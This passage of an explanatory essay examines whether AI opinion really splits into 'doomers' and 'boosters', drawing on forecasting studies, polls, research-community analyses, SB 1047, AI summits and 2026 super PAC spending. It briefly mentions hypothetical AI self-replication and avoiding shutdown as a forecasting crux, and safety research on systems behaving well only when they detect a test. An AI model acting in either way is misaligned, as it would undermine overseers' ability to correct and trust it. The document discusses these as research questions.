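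Misunderstanding does not seem to explain this, since each group could summarise the other's case well. The institute therefore asked participants for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theory but said they would respond to a demonstration, and the concerned group would become somewhat less worried if years of progress produced none. Even so, the institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Questions that get heavy news coverage, such as AI's near-term effect on the economy, were even weaker cruxes.

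The groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a population collapse or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave a 40% chance. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this in 2045, and the median sceptic expected it in 2450.

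The institute traced part of the remaining difference to habits of thought. Sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that the arrival of humans had often wiped out less intelligent large animals. The concerned group also put more trust in arguments with many steps, which is Pinker's complaint about doomers. One reader of the institute's summary pointed out that the concerned participants saw it the other way round. Their own account began by saying that survival "requires many things to go right", a point missing from the sceptics' version of their case. If so, each side thinks the other's argument depends on many steps.

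This study cannot show that opinion has two peaks, because the institute chose participants for their opposing views. It does show how far apart people at the two ends are and how little argument changes their minds. The figures in other samples depend just as much on who is in them. In its earlier tournament in 2022, the institute did not pick the superforecasters and AI experts for their opinions on AI, and the two groups' medians were much closer together. By contrast, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the estimates of an audience at Harvard University who had chosen to spend an evening on the subject.

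| Who answered | How the organisers found them | Median chance of an AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 11 sceptics | Recruited for thinking the risk low | 0.12% |
| 88 superforecasters | Entered a forecasting tournament | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | Entered a forecasting tournament | 3% |
| 1,321 AI authors | Had published in leading venues | 5% |
| 11 concerned experts | Recommended for thinking the risk high | 20% |
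| Harvard audience | Came to an event about the risk | 40–60% |

Some questions concerned extinction by 2100, while others set no date or included a permanent loss of human power. But the differences between the rows are far too large for wording alone to explain, and the groups not selected for their views on AI all have medians of 5% or less. Someone who heard only from the sceptics and the Harvard audience would think that opinion on AI fell into two groups.

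The Forecasting Research Institute's newer work makes the superforecasters look less like boosters. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked its regular panel about a disaster smaller than extinction, an event driven by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%. People who think extinction very improbable can therefore be more worried than the experts about serious accidents, a combination that neither "doomer" nor "booster" describes.

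### What podcast guests disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tested the common assumption that doomers and boosters have different values. They collected 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show, from 2018 to 2026, and used language models to break each expert guest's opinions about AI into a conclusion and the premises behind it. Two models worked separately and a third combined their results. Each premise was classified as a present fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement.

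They then paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one on the same subject and looked for the premises that clashed. On existential risk, 40% of the clashes were about cause and effect and 26% were about forecasts. Clashes over values made up 11%, fewer than expected given the number of value premises, and clashes over present facts were also rarer than expected. Forecasts accounted for a larger share of the clashes about jobs than of those about existential risk.

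LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has put the chance of catastrophe at 99%, both think extinction would be terrible. They disagree about whether progress will be slow enough for safeguards to keep up, and whether anyone could recover from a failure. LeCun expects AI to advance gradually, and thinks people will have assistants at least as clever as any system trying to manipulate them. He expects these assistants to block manipulation the way a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares controlling a superintelligence forever to building a perpetual motion machine, since the software would have to run for a century or more without one serious bug.

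Koçak and colleagues sum up the dispute over extinction as "design versus emergence", or whether the makers of AI can foresee and control what they make or it will do things beyond human foresight. This is close to Field's distinction between tool and agent, and to the disagreement between Andreessen, who thinks people will always own and control AI, and MIRI, which thinks they will not. These three different kinds of evidence point to one real disagreement. But people can hold positions anywhere between the two sides, and their position does not determine their views on jobs or copyright.

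Values and definitions played a larger part in the debate about artificial companions than in the others, although the sample was too small for Koçak and colleagues to be sure. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, argued on the podcast that conversation with AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute her measurements but doubted whether comfort from a machine counts as the good that people want from one another.

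Koçak and colleagues' method also assumes two sides, since it compares only optimists with pessimists. Even so, the paired conclusions often did not contradict each other. On existential risk, 82% of the pairs were contradictory, meaning that one person could not consistently hold both conclusions, but only 37% were on jobs and 26% on relationships. An optimist and a pessimist about jobs may both be right, because AI can create new kinds of work and also make incomes more unequal. In 40 of the pairs on existential risk, the optimist and the pessimist were the same person, sometimes in different episodes, and the researchers had to leave those pairs out.

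This result calls for caution, partly because one host chose all the guests. He favours scientists and technologists, so the podcast probably has too few trade unionists and too few critics who think AI is oversold. Guests also tend not to state their values, and an analysis of transcripts might mistake silence for agreement. Koçak and colleagues answer that they also used their models to look for unstated premises, and that the Forecasting Research Institute reached much the same result after giving people weeks to make their hidden values explicit. The answer is reasonable, but it relies on the models' guesses about what the speakers left out.

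An earlier version of *Why They Disagree*, issued by the business school INSEAD, framed the subject as a contest between "doomer" and "boomer" perspectives. The 2026 version classifies conclusions instead of people, which is better because the same person can be optimistic about jobs and alarmed about superintelligence.

### The public: worried, hopeful and not very partisan

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. If the public were divided into doomers and accelerationists, the accelerationists would make up about one adult in twelve.

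Other polls found similar views, but the percentages varied. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls from 2026, each of which worded the question differently, and found that between 55% and 77% of respondents said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it, and that they were optimistic about scientific advances but worried about jobs.

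Polls show this mixture of hope and worry. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten adults want the government to make it a priority to keep AI under human control, and as many want it to protect workers. About half also called promoting innovation extremely or very important, so at least three in ten want both control and innovation. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, which has little to do with theories of superintelligence or enthusiasm for progress.

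Fear of extinction is common as well. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely. In the same poll, 85% of those who had used AI chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) asks how such a belief affects people who hold it and keep using chatbots. It may have little effect, since one person giving up a chatbot does not make anyone safer. It is also easy to tell a pollster that something terrible is "somewhat likely". The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported in September, after Coxon's resignation, that about two-thirds of those polled saw at least a moderate risk. By the loosest definition, then, most Americans are doomers, which makes the word nearly useless for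 picking out a group.

Opinions on AI differ by party, but only to a limited extent. Hendrix found Democrats more worried than Republicans in the polls that gave results by party. Yet Ortutay and Sanders describe concern about the speed of development in both parties, and few Americans thought either party would handle AI better than the other. President Trump has refused to slow AI down for fear of losing ground to China, and 67% disapproved of his handling of the issue. Koçak and colleagues worry that disputes now based on forecasts could become disputes about identity. The 2026 polls suggest this had not yet happened among American voters.

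The effect of country on opinion is harder to judge because all of these polls surveyed only Americans. They leave out the moderators in Nairobi and the governments that fear missing out on AI. Among researchers, Grace and colleagues found in 2016, 2022 and 2023 that those who had taken their first degree in Asia expected machines to match people at every task significantly sooner than those who had taken it in North America. Where people come from affects what they expect, but expecting this sooner could make one person eager and another afraid.

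Experts and the public differ most clearly over how fast AI should develop. In 2023, 39% of AI researchers said that faster progress would make them more optimistic, while in 2026 only 8% of Americans thought that AI was moving too slowly. The two polls are only roughly comparable, because they used different questions and were taken three years apart. The survey that Sandle reported also suggests that researchers have moved closer to the public since 2023.

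## What the two-camp frame does to research

Opinion on AI does not fall into two camps, but the two-camp frame could still harm research if researchers, editors and foundations acted on it. Critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI already causes, that AI safety and AI ethics researchers work apart, and that this split hides work belonging to both fields. All three complaints concern the quarrel between ethicists and safety researchers, which is older than the one between doomers and boosters. The two-camp frame may therefore have made the older quarrel worse, but it cannot have started it.

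### The distraction argument

Kate Crawford complained in 2016 that worry about existential risk from AI draws attention away from present harms, and a *Nature* editorial repeated the complaint in June 2023. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial's closing contrast between "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk and serious discussion of "actual risks". Calling only the latter "actual" assumes the point in dispute, because people who fear extinction think that risk is actual too.

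Most versions of the argument appeared in interviews, blogs and opinion pieces, which rarely spell out each step. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the argument as two premises and a conclusion.

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - It increases hype and investment in AI.
   - Technology executives come to dominate public discussion of AI policy, where they argue for regulating themselves.
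   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
   - Political leaders aim their proposed laws at AI that does not exist yet.
2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts people from the real harms AI causes today.

Conclusion: talk of existential risk distracts people from the real harms AI causes today.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each of the four effects is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone if it happened.

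Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains both the money and the worry. Executives are prominent in AI policy debates, but they were also prominent in debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the dangers. Present failures can still hurt a company's brand when it steers the conversation towards the future, which is why Google took its Gemini image generator offline in 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. In the same year, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from taking safety concerns to regulators. A company that wanted to advertise its dangers would have little reason to do that. On the fourth effect, Swoboda and colleagues point to American laws and orders that dealt with deepfakes, fraud and bias.

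They also doubt the second premise, because attention to one risk need not reduce attention to another. But they concede some trade-offs. For example, removing biased and abusive material from training data looks urgent to someone worried about present harms but may look useless to someone worried about superintelligence.

Their case against the causal claims is good, but their evidence for the conclusion has a gap. They note that Google searches about AI ethics have held steady or risen and that ethics organisations still receive funding. This shows that attention to present harms did not fall. The critics' claim is that it would have risen further if nobody had been talking about extinction, and a rising line on a graph cannot refute that. The four effects also leave out research itself. A critic could accept every reply and still believe that gifted students choose alignment over bias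 because alignment has the fellowships. (One of the seven philosophers and social scientists behind the analysis works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, but readers can check the reasoning for themselves.)

The argument came back in force after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) called extinction a fantasy that distracts from real damage. In Belgium, Walraven (2026) wrote in *Doemdenkbeelden domineren niet zomaar AI-debat* that people who focus on hypothetical risks lose sight of actual damage. Gary Marcus (2026) was more careful. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, he thought that constant attention to end-of-the-world fantasies had made things worse, but he welcomed Coxon's account of what people inside the laboratories believe. He wanted journalists to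 separate what Coxon could know from what Coxon was guessing.

Timnit Gebru gave a fuller version of this argument on 1 October 2026, after winning a Right Livelihood Award. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she says that Musk, Altman and Amodei market their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when the public should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". She thinks they are lobbying to police themselves so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. Swoboda and colleagues reply that executives have always dominated such debates, but this does not refute her argument. Gebru could agree and say that they now do it by talking about extinction. Her argument does depend on the systems being as unreliable as she says, which the people she criticises dispute.

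### What extinction headlines did to 10,800 readers

Part of the distraction argument is a psychological claim that researchers can test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. Two had only American participants (3,000 and 4,800 people), and the other had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons.

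Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about AI's present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines came from real articles, which Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

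The table gives the effect of reading about extinction, in points on the rating scale.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

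Extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not reliably make people care less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, and in the first study they also made people think AI was more capable of causing those harms. Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

One result does support the critics. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and because testing that many will produce some effects by chance, they adjusted for this. The drop then narrowly missed significance, with an adjusted P-value of 0.051 against the usual limit of 0.05. It also did not recur in the larger Study 3. The published figures (+0.11, with an unadjusted P-value of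 0.45) imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 either way, so the true effect there probably lay between −0.2 and +0.4. A small distraction is still possible, but one as large as Study 2 suggested is unlikely.

The article's title and discussion both say flatly that talk of extinction does not distract people from present harms. The results section more cautiously reports that Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes was also careful, saying that attention to distant dangers does not "automatically" reduce attention to present ones. Some readers have gone much further. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, cites the experiment and says the distraction claim "simply is not true".

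A survey experiment cannot show that much. Participants could give every harm a nine out of ten, because rating one harm highly did not require rating another lower. An editor has one front page, a foundation has a fixed sum to give away and a doctoral student writes one thesis, so each has to choose. Participants also answered after reading five headlines once, and asking them about bias reminded them of it. The experiment did not test the effect of reading about extinction every week for a year without being asked about other harms.

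*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were people, makes the same distinction. It counts the experiment as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention are affected. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave documented harms out of view. Measuring the effect on institutions would mean counting things other than opinions, such as the articles a newspaper ran on each subject or the grants a foundation refused.

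Some campaigners have drawn a different lesson, that talk of extinction has not even produced the lasting public pressure it was meant to. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot see themselves in the story. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. Most of them work for organisations that want the public to press for regulation of AI, so they had a practical reason to get the answer right. But they published in November 2025, before the surge of public attention that followed Coxon's warning.

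### Do the two fields work apart?

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured the distance between safety and ethics researchers in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 that contained at least one of 216 key terms, such as "reward hacking" for safety or "algorithmic bias" for ethics, and that a language model judged to be about one of the two fields. About 45% used only safety terms, 46% only ethics terms and 9.5% (609 papers) both. Roytburg and Miller then linked every pair of researchers who had written a paper together.

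They found that 83.1% of collaborations joined two people from the same field. If researchers had picked their co-authors at random, the figure would have been about half, so the separation is real. It is probably smaller than 83.1% suggests, however. Of the 4,564 researchers with at least two papers in the collection, 27% had used only safety terms, 22% had used only ethics terms and 51% had used both. The headline figure seems to have no place for that last group. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers and that 68.2% of ethicists' were with other ethicists. For every collaboration across the gap, then, there were

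0.735 ÷ 0.265 ≈ 2.77

within safety and

0.682 ÷ 0.318 ≈ 2.14

within ethics. The share within either field is therefore

(2.77 + 2.14) ÷ (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 0.831.

This is exactly the published 83.1%, and it leaves no collaborations for people who belong to both camps. The calculation must have either left out half of the researchers or assigned each of them to one side. Counting all of them as bridges would also be wrong, because a researcher needed only one term from each list to count as mixed, and "transparency" was on the ethics list while "explainability" was on the safety list.

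Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the fields depends on very few people and papers. By their account, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the links, and the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes from a safety researcher to an ethicist. But when they randomly shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the same researchers, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the routes. Most of this concentration therefore comes from a pattern found throughout science, in which a few prolific people write papers with many others.

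Their figures for distance show how often a chain of five or fewer co-authorships connected two researchers. It did so in 23.6% of cases for two safety researchers, 15.0% for two ethicists, and 16.9% for a safety researcher and an ethicist. The last figure is lower than the 21.5% that random labels would give, but ethicists were still, surprisingly, slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another. They look like a scattered set of small groups rather than a single camp.

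None of this shows hostility. Heart surgeons and dermatologists also seldom write papers together, and they aren't hostile to each other. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) looked for hostility more directly, by examining what researchers in each field write about the other. The study collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety. A language model scored all but 19 of them on how far they engaged with the other field and how far they combined its concerns with their own.

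| How the paper treats the other field | Papers |
|---|---|
| Hardly engages with it (95.4%) | 3,373 |
| Sets its concerns alongside, without discussing them | 72 |
| Engages with it and tries to connect the two | 59 |
| Rejects its approach | 32 |

Open attacks are rare, and most come from ethicists. About 1.5% of ethics papers and 0.3% of safety papers rejected the other field's approach, for example by arguing that people who fear losing control of AI assume it works when it often doesn't. Safety papers mentioned ethics more often than ethics papers mentioned safety (40% against 25%), but usually only in passing.

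Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the 95.4% "disengagement" and define it as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tension between the fields. Their scores cannot show whether an omission was deliberate. Someone who writes about mislabelled photographs without mentioning Gebru is probably not refusing to deal with that tension. The scores are also rough. When the two researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with the model only moderately. Agreement became substantial after they read its explanations, which may have swayed them.

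Anger is also hard to detect in published papers. Referees remove insults, and much of the quarrel took place in talks, on social media and on forums such as LessWrong, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge their collection may not capture. A researcher who despises the other field may not cite it at all. The best test would compare this gap with the gap between two neighbouring fields that have never quarrelled, which neither study did. Until someone does, specialisation is the simpler explanation, since the two fields began in different disciplines and their members attend different conferences.

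### One problem under two names

Specialisation can still waste effort if each side solves problems that the other has already solved. In an earlier study, *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large databases on 1 November 2023, followed up references from eleven influential papers, and narrowed nearly 2,800 results to 383 papers on making AI safe. They sorted these into eight groups by the risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails when some of its training examples are mislabelled. Others dealt with deliberate attacks, machines that explore dangerously while learning, or systems that nobody can monitor. The few papers on existential risk fell in the smallest group, on undesirable behaviour.

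On this evidence, someone who thinks AI safety is only about extinction is wrong about most of what safety researchers publish. The review has its own bias, though, because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" and "align", and so included many engineers who may never have considered themselves part of an AI safety community. They also left out most unpublished drafts and all forums, where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. Still, the breadth of the work they found supports their worry that engineers who don't believe in doom will avoid safety work if they think they have to believe in it to take part.

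Both fields, for example, try to explain machines' decisions. Ethicists usually call this explainability and safety researchers call it interpretability.

Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants by adding their income in thousands to twice their years in the job, and subtracting 15 if they live in certain postcodes. It lends to anyone who scores at least 50. An applicant who earns 45,000, has held her job for five years and lives in one of those postcodes scores

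45 + (2 × 5) − 15 = 40,

and the bank turns her down. An ethicist would ask what explanation the bank owes her. One common answer is a counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change that would have altered the result. Here the bank could say that she would have got the loan if she had earned 10,000 more. This is true and she can act on it, but it hides the fact that she would also have got the loan at her present income in another postcode. If the postcodes track ethnicity, the convenient explanation has concealed the discrimination.

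A real model may have millions of internal settings, none of them labelled "postcode". It may never have received postcodes but inferred them from shopping habits. To find out whether it uses them, researchers have to look inside the model. Safety researchers have practised this because they want to know, for instance, whether a system behaves well only when it detects a test. One method is to train a probe, a small program that reads a property off the model's internal activity. If a probe can recover the postcode, the researcher can alter that part of the activity and see whether the bank's answer changes.

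Safety researchers need ethicists' knowledge of who will use an explanation and what would count as a fair one, and ethicists need safety researchers' ability to check whether the explanation matches what the model did. Both fields also risk misreading what their tools detect. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a study by Levinstein and Herrmann, which warned that probes meant to detect whether a statement is true may have been detecting whether it contains a negation. An auditor looking for ethnicity in the bank's model could make the same kind of mistake. Both fields already use counterfactual explanations, but tracing a model's internal circuits, a technique from safety research, is not yet common in ethics.

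Keeping the fields apart can also let a fix for one problem make another worse. For example, methods that stop a language model from producing abuse can bias it against marginalised groups, and it is harder to train a model to both protect private data and resist attacks than to do only one. Researchers need to study such side effects jointly, yet none of the 59 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed as connecting the fields dealt with resistance to attacks, while a fifth of the disengaged papers did.

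Some researchers tried to join the two fields before ChatGPT. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argued, two years before Kasirzadeh's paper on accumulative risk, that the political and social harms of existing AI could make other threats to humanity worse. The paper shows that the two subjects could be studied together. Published papers cannot show how much the quarrel discouraged more such work, because they do not include the studies that researchers decided not to attempt.

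### Who pays for what

The distraction argument is most plausible when it concerns funding, because money is limited even if worry may not be. It is also hardest to test there, because nobody divides budgets neatly into "safety" and "ethics". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left funding out of their analysis, although they suspect that money and politics may be the main causes of confrontation between the fields.

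The available figures don't show whether AI safety or AI ethics has more money. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the forecasting study of concerned experts and sceptics, invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them within five months. That October, ten American foundations, including MacArthur and Omidyar Network, pledged $500 million over five years to a programme called Humanity AI. It covers AI's effects on democracy, education, culture and work, which are closer to the concerns of AI ethics, but much of the money will go to things other than research. The first figure is for a single call for proposals and the second is for a broad programme, and neither includes what AI companies spend on their own staff.

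If the $40 million had not gone to alignment, it would probably not have gone to research on biased hiring software, because the donors gave it out of fear of catastrophe. Competition for resources is more plausible within a company, where a manager can move staff from one team to another. But the technology companies that laid off their ethics teams in early 2023 were cutting jobs in general, and an executive doesn't need a theory of superintelligence to cut an ethics team to save money or avoid criticism.

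Commercial money also influences research unrelated to either camp. In *Timnit Gebru*, a Scientific American interview (Satyanarayana, 2026), Gebru complains of a "corporate-driven agenda" in which researchers ask what they could do with all the data and all the chips in the world. She finds this dull and thinks it prevents innovation. A student who cannot afford those chips will have trouble competing in either camp's field.

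American politics has probably changed research on present harms more than any argument about doom. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, a major funder of American university research, announced that it was ending awards that did not fit its priorities, including those on diversity and on misinformation. Bias and misinformation are central subjects of AI ethics, so that field was more exposed to the cuts than AI safety. But the foundation cut such grants across the sciences, including in subjects unrelated to AI, so the AI debate cannot have been the reason.

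A smaller change fits the two-camp frame better. Wired reported in March 2025 that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which housed the US AI Safety Institute, had revised its agreement with outside researchers. The agency dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it sought and asked for work on reducing "ideological bias". In June the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Andreessen had put "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" on one list of enemies in 2023, and the agency now removed both fields' vocabulary from one document, although the safety researchers and ethicists affected had mostly never written a paper together. Officials who wanted less talk of bias and fewer limits on industry could have made the change without Andreessen's influence.

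## What the two-camp frame does to law and policy

Officials who drop the words "AI safety" from a document may see the debate as two camps, or they may have other reasons and find the labels convenient. The same uncertainty about motives applies to laws and summits on a larger scale, because companies would lobby, parties would compete and governments would worry about China even if nobody talked about doomers. The frame matters only where the labels led to a result that those interests would not have produced alone.

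### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill aimed at the largest AI models. In its final form it applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, a threshold no publicly known model had reached at the time. Developers would have had to write a safety plan and follow it, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire outside auditors and protect staff who reported dangers. California's attorney general could have sued a company whose lack of reasonable care led to a "critical harm", such as a biological weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage.

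Many opponents dismissed the bill as the work of doomers. LeCun blamed "delusional" think tanks for the idea of existential risk behind it. The label had some basis, since one of the bill's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 statement on extinction. But the bill mostly covered harms that human criminals could cause with a model's help, and its supporters included Hinton, Bengio, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women. OpenAI, which AFP later placed in its cautious middle, opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

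The labels distracted from a more useful argument about what an AI law should regulate. Andrew Ng thought that lawmakers should regulate applications, and compared AI to the electric motor, which can drive a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. A supporter of the bill could reply that nobody can police every use of a model once it has been published or stolen. Governor Gavin Newsom took a position closer to Ng's when he vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote that it could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a company was using its system for critical decisions or with sensitive data. An AI ethicist might make that last objection. "Booster" is a poor description of Newsom, who had also signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous month, on subjects such as deepfakes.

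Ordinary interests are enough to explain the veto. Newsom noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Google, Meta and venture capital firms lobbied against the bill, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Party affiliation explains little, because Democrats wrote the bill, passed it and vetoed it.

### From Bletchley to Paris

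The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the European Union that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to test them. In February 2025 President Macron hosted the third summit in Paris under a new name, the AI Action Summit, and announced €109 billion of investment in France. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the delegates that he had come to talk about opportunity and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". Three days later the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute.

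The details don't fit the story of boosters beating doomers very well. The Paris declaration dealt at length with inclusion, working conditions, energy use and access to AI for poorer countries. These concerns are closer to those of AI ethicists than of investors, and the United States refused to sign. Britain, the other government that refused, wanted more attention to danger, complaining that the text did not deal seriously enough with national security and lacked practical clarity about global governance. So the worry about catastrophe lost ground in Paris partly to the ethicists' subjects.

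The renaming in London had the opposite effect. The government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept its work on weapons and cyberattacks, and added a team to study crime, including fraud and images of child abuse. In July 2025 it also launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment. It therefore continued to study catastrophic risks, now under the name of security, but dropped bias, the subject that AI ethics cared about. Anyone who expected a defeat for the doomers would have expected it to drop catastrophic risks and keep bias.

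Other events explain most of the change. Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 and immediately revoked his predecessor's main order on AI. In the same week the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost, which made governments more afraid of falling behind. Britain's Labour government wanted economic growth and good relations with Washington, and was delaying the binding rules on powerful models that it had promised at the 2024 election. The frame may still have had a small influence on the choice of name. "Safety" had come to sound like one side's word and "security" had not, so a minister could keep the work going under the new name.

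Vance also argued in Paris that when a huge, established company calls for safety regulation, people should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. The argument came up again in 2026.

### Super PACs and the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in 2026. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI groups spent a total of $79 million across 68 seats in Congress, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million, and wanted light regulation and one national set of rules to override state laws. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another of its biggest donors. Public First set out to counter it and wanted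 stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's part in Public First was somewhat indirect. In February it announced $20 million for a related nonprofit, Public First Action (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending that money on elections (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026), but Amodei himself gave the super PAC network $1 million. By the end of June the nonprofit said it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

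Reporters described this as a contest between two sides. Stan used the subheading "Two camps", and Fortune divided the spending between "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety" groups, which are milder terms for boosters and doomers. The two networks' practical disagreement was narrower, mainly about how strict the rules should be and whether Congress should stop the states from making their own. Someone who dismisses the risk of extinction may still want California to regulate hiring software, and someone who fears it may prefer one strong national law to fifty weak state laws.

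The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of advanced models. In June he ran in the Democratic primary for a seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge's analysis of federal records puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which was still

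21.3 ÷ 50.7 ≈ 42%

of everything the two networks spent on primaries. Some of the advertisements against Bores were about his old job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities, and not about AI at all. He came second. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future spent its money to replace one supporter of regulation with another.

A defender of the network might say that its spending would make other politicians afraid to cross the industry. Bores instead said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", a remark that Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes from Sledge's article. Altman himself concluded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

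In November, a candidate's party mattered more than support from either network. Each network ran one arm for Republicans and one for Democrats. By July, Leading the Future had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans and $7.2 million supporting Democrats, according to Citation Needed's tracker. Democrats took both houses of Congress, and in the closest races most of the Republicans backed by either network lost. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham in South Carolina, its largest outlay on a competitive race, and she lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. When many voters talked about "AI", they meant electricity bills and water, which neither network had built its campaign around.

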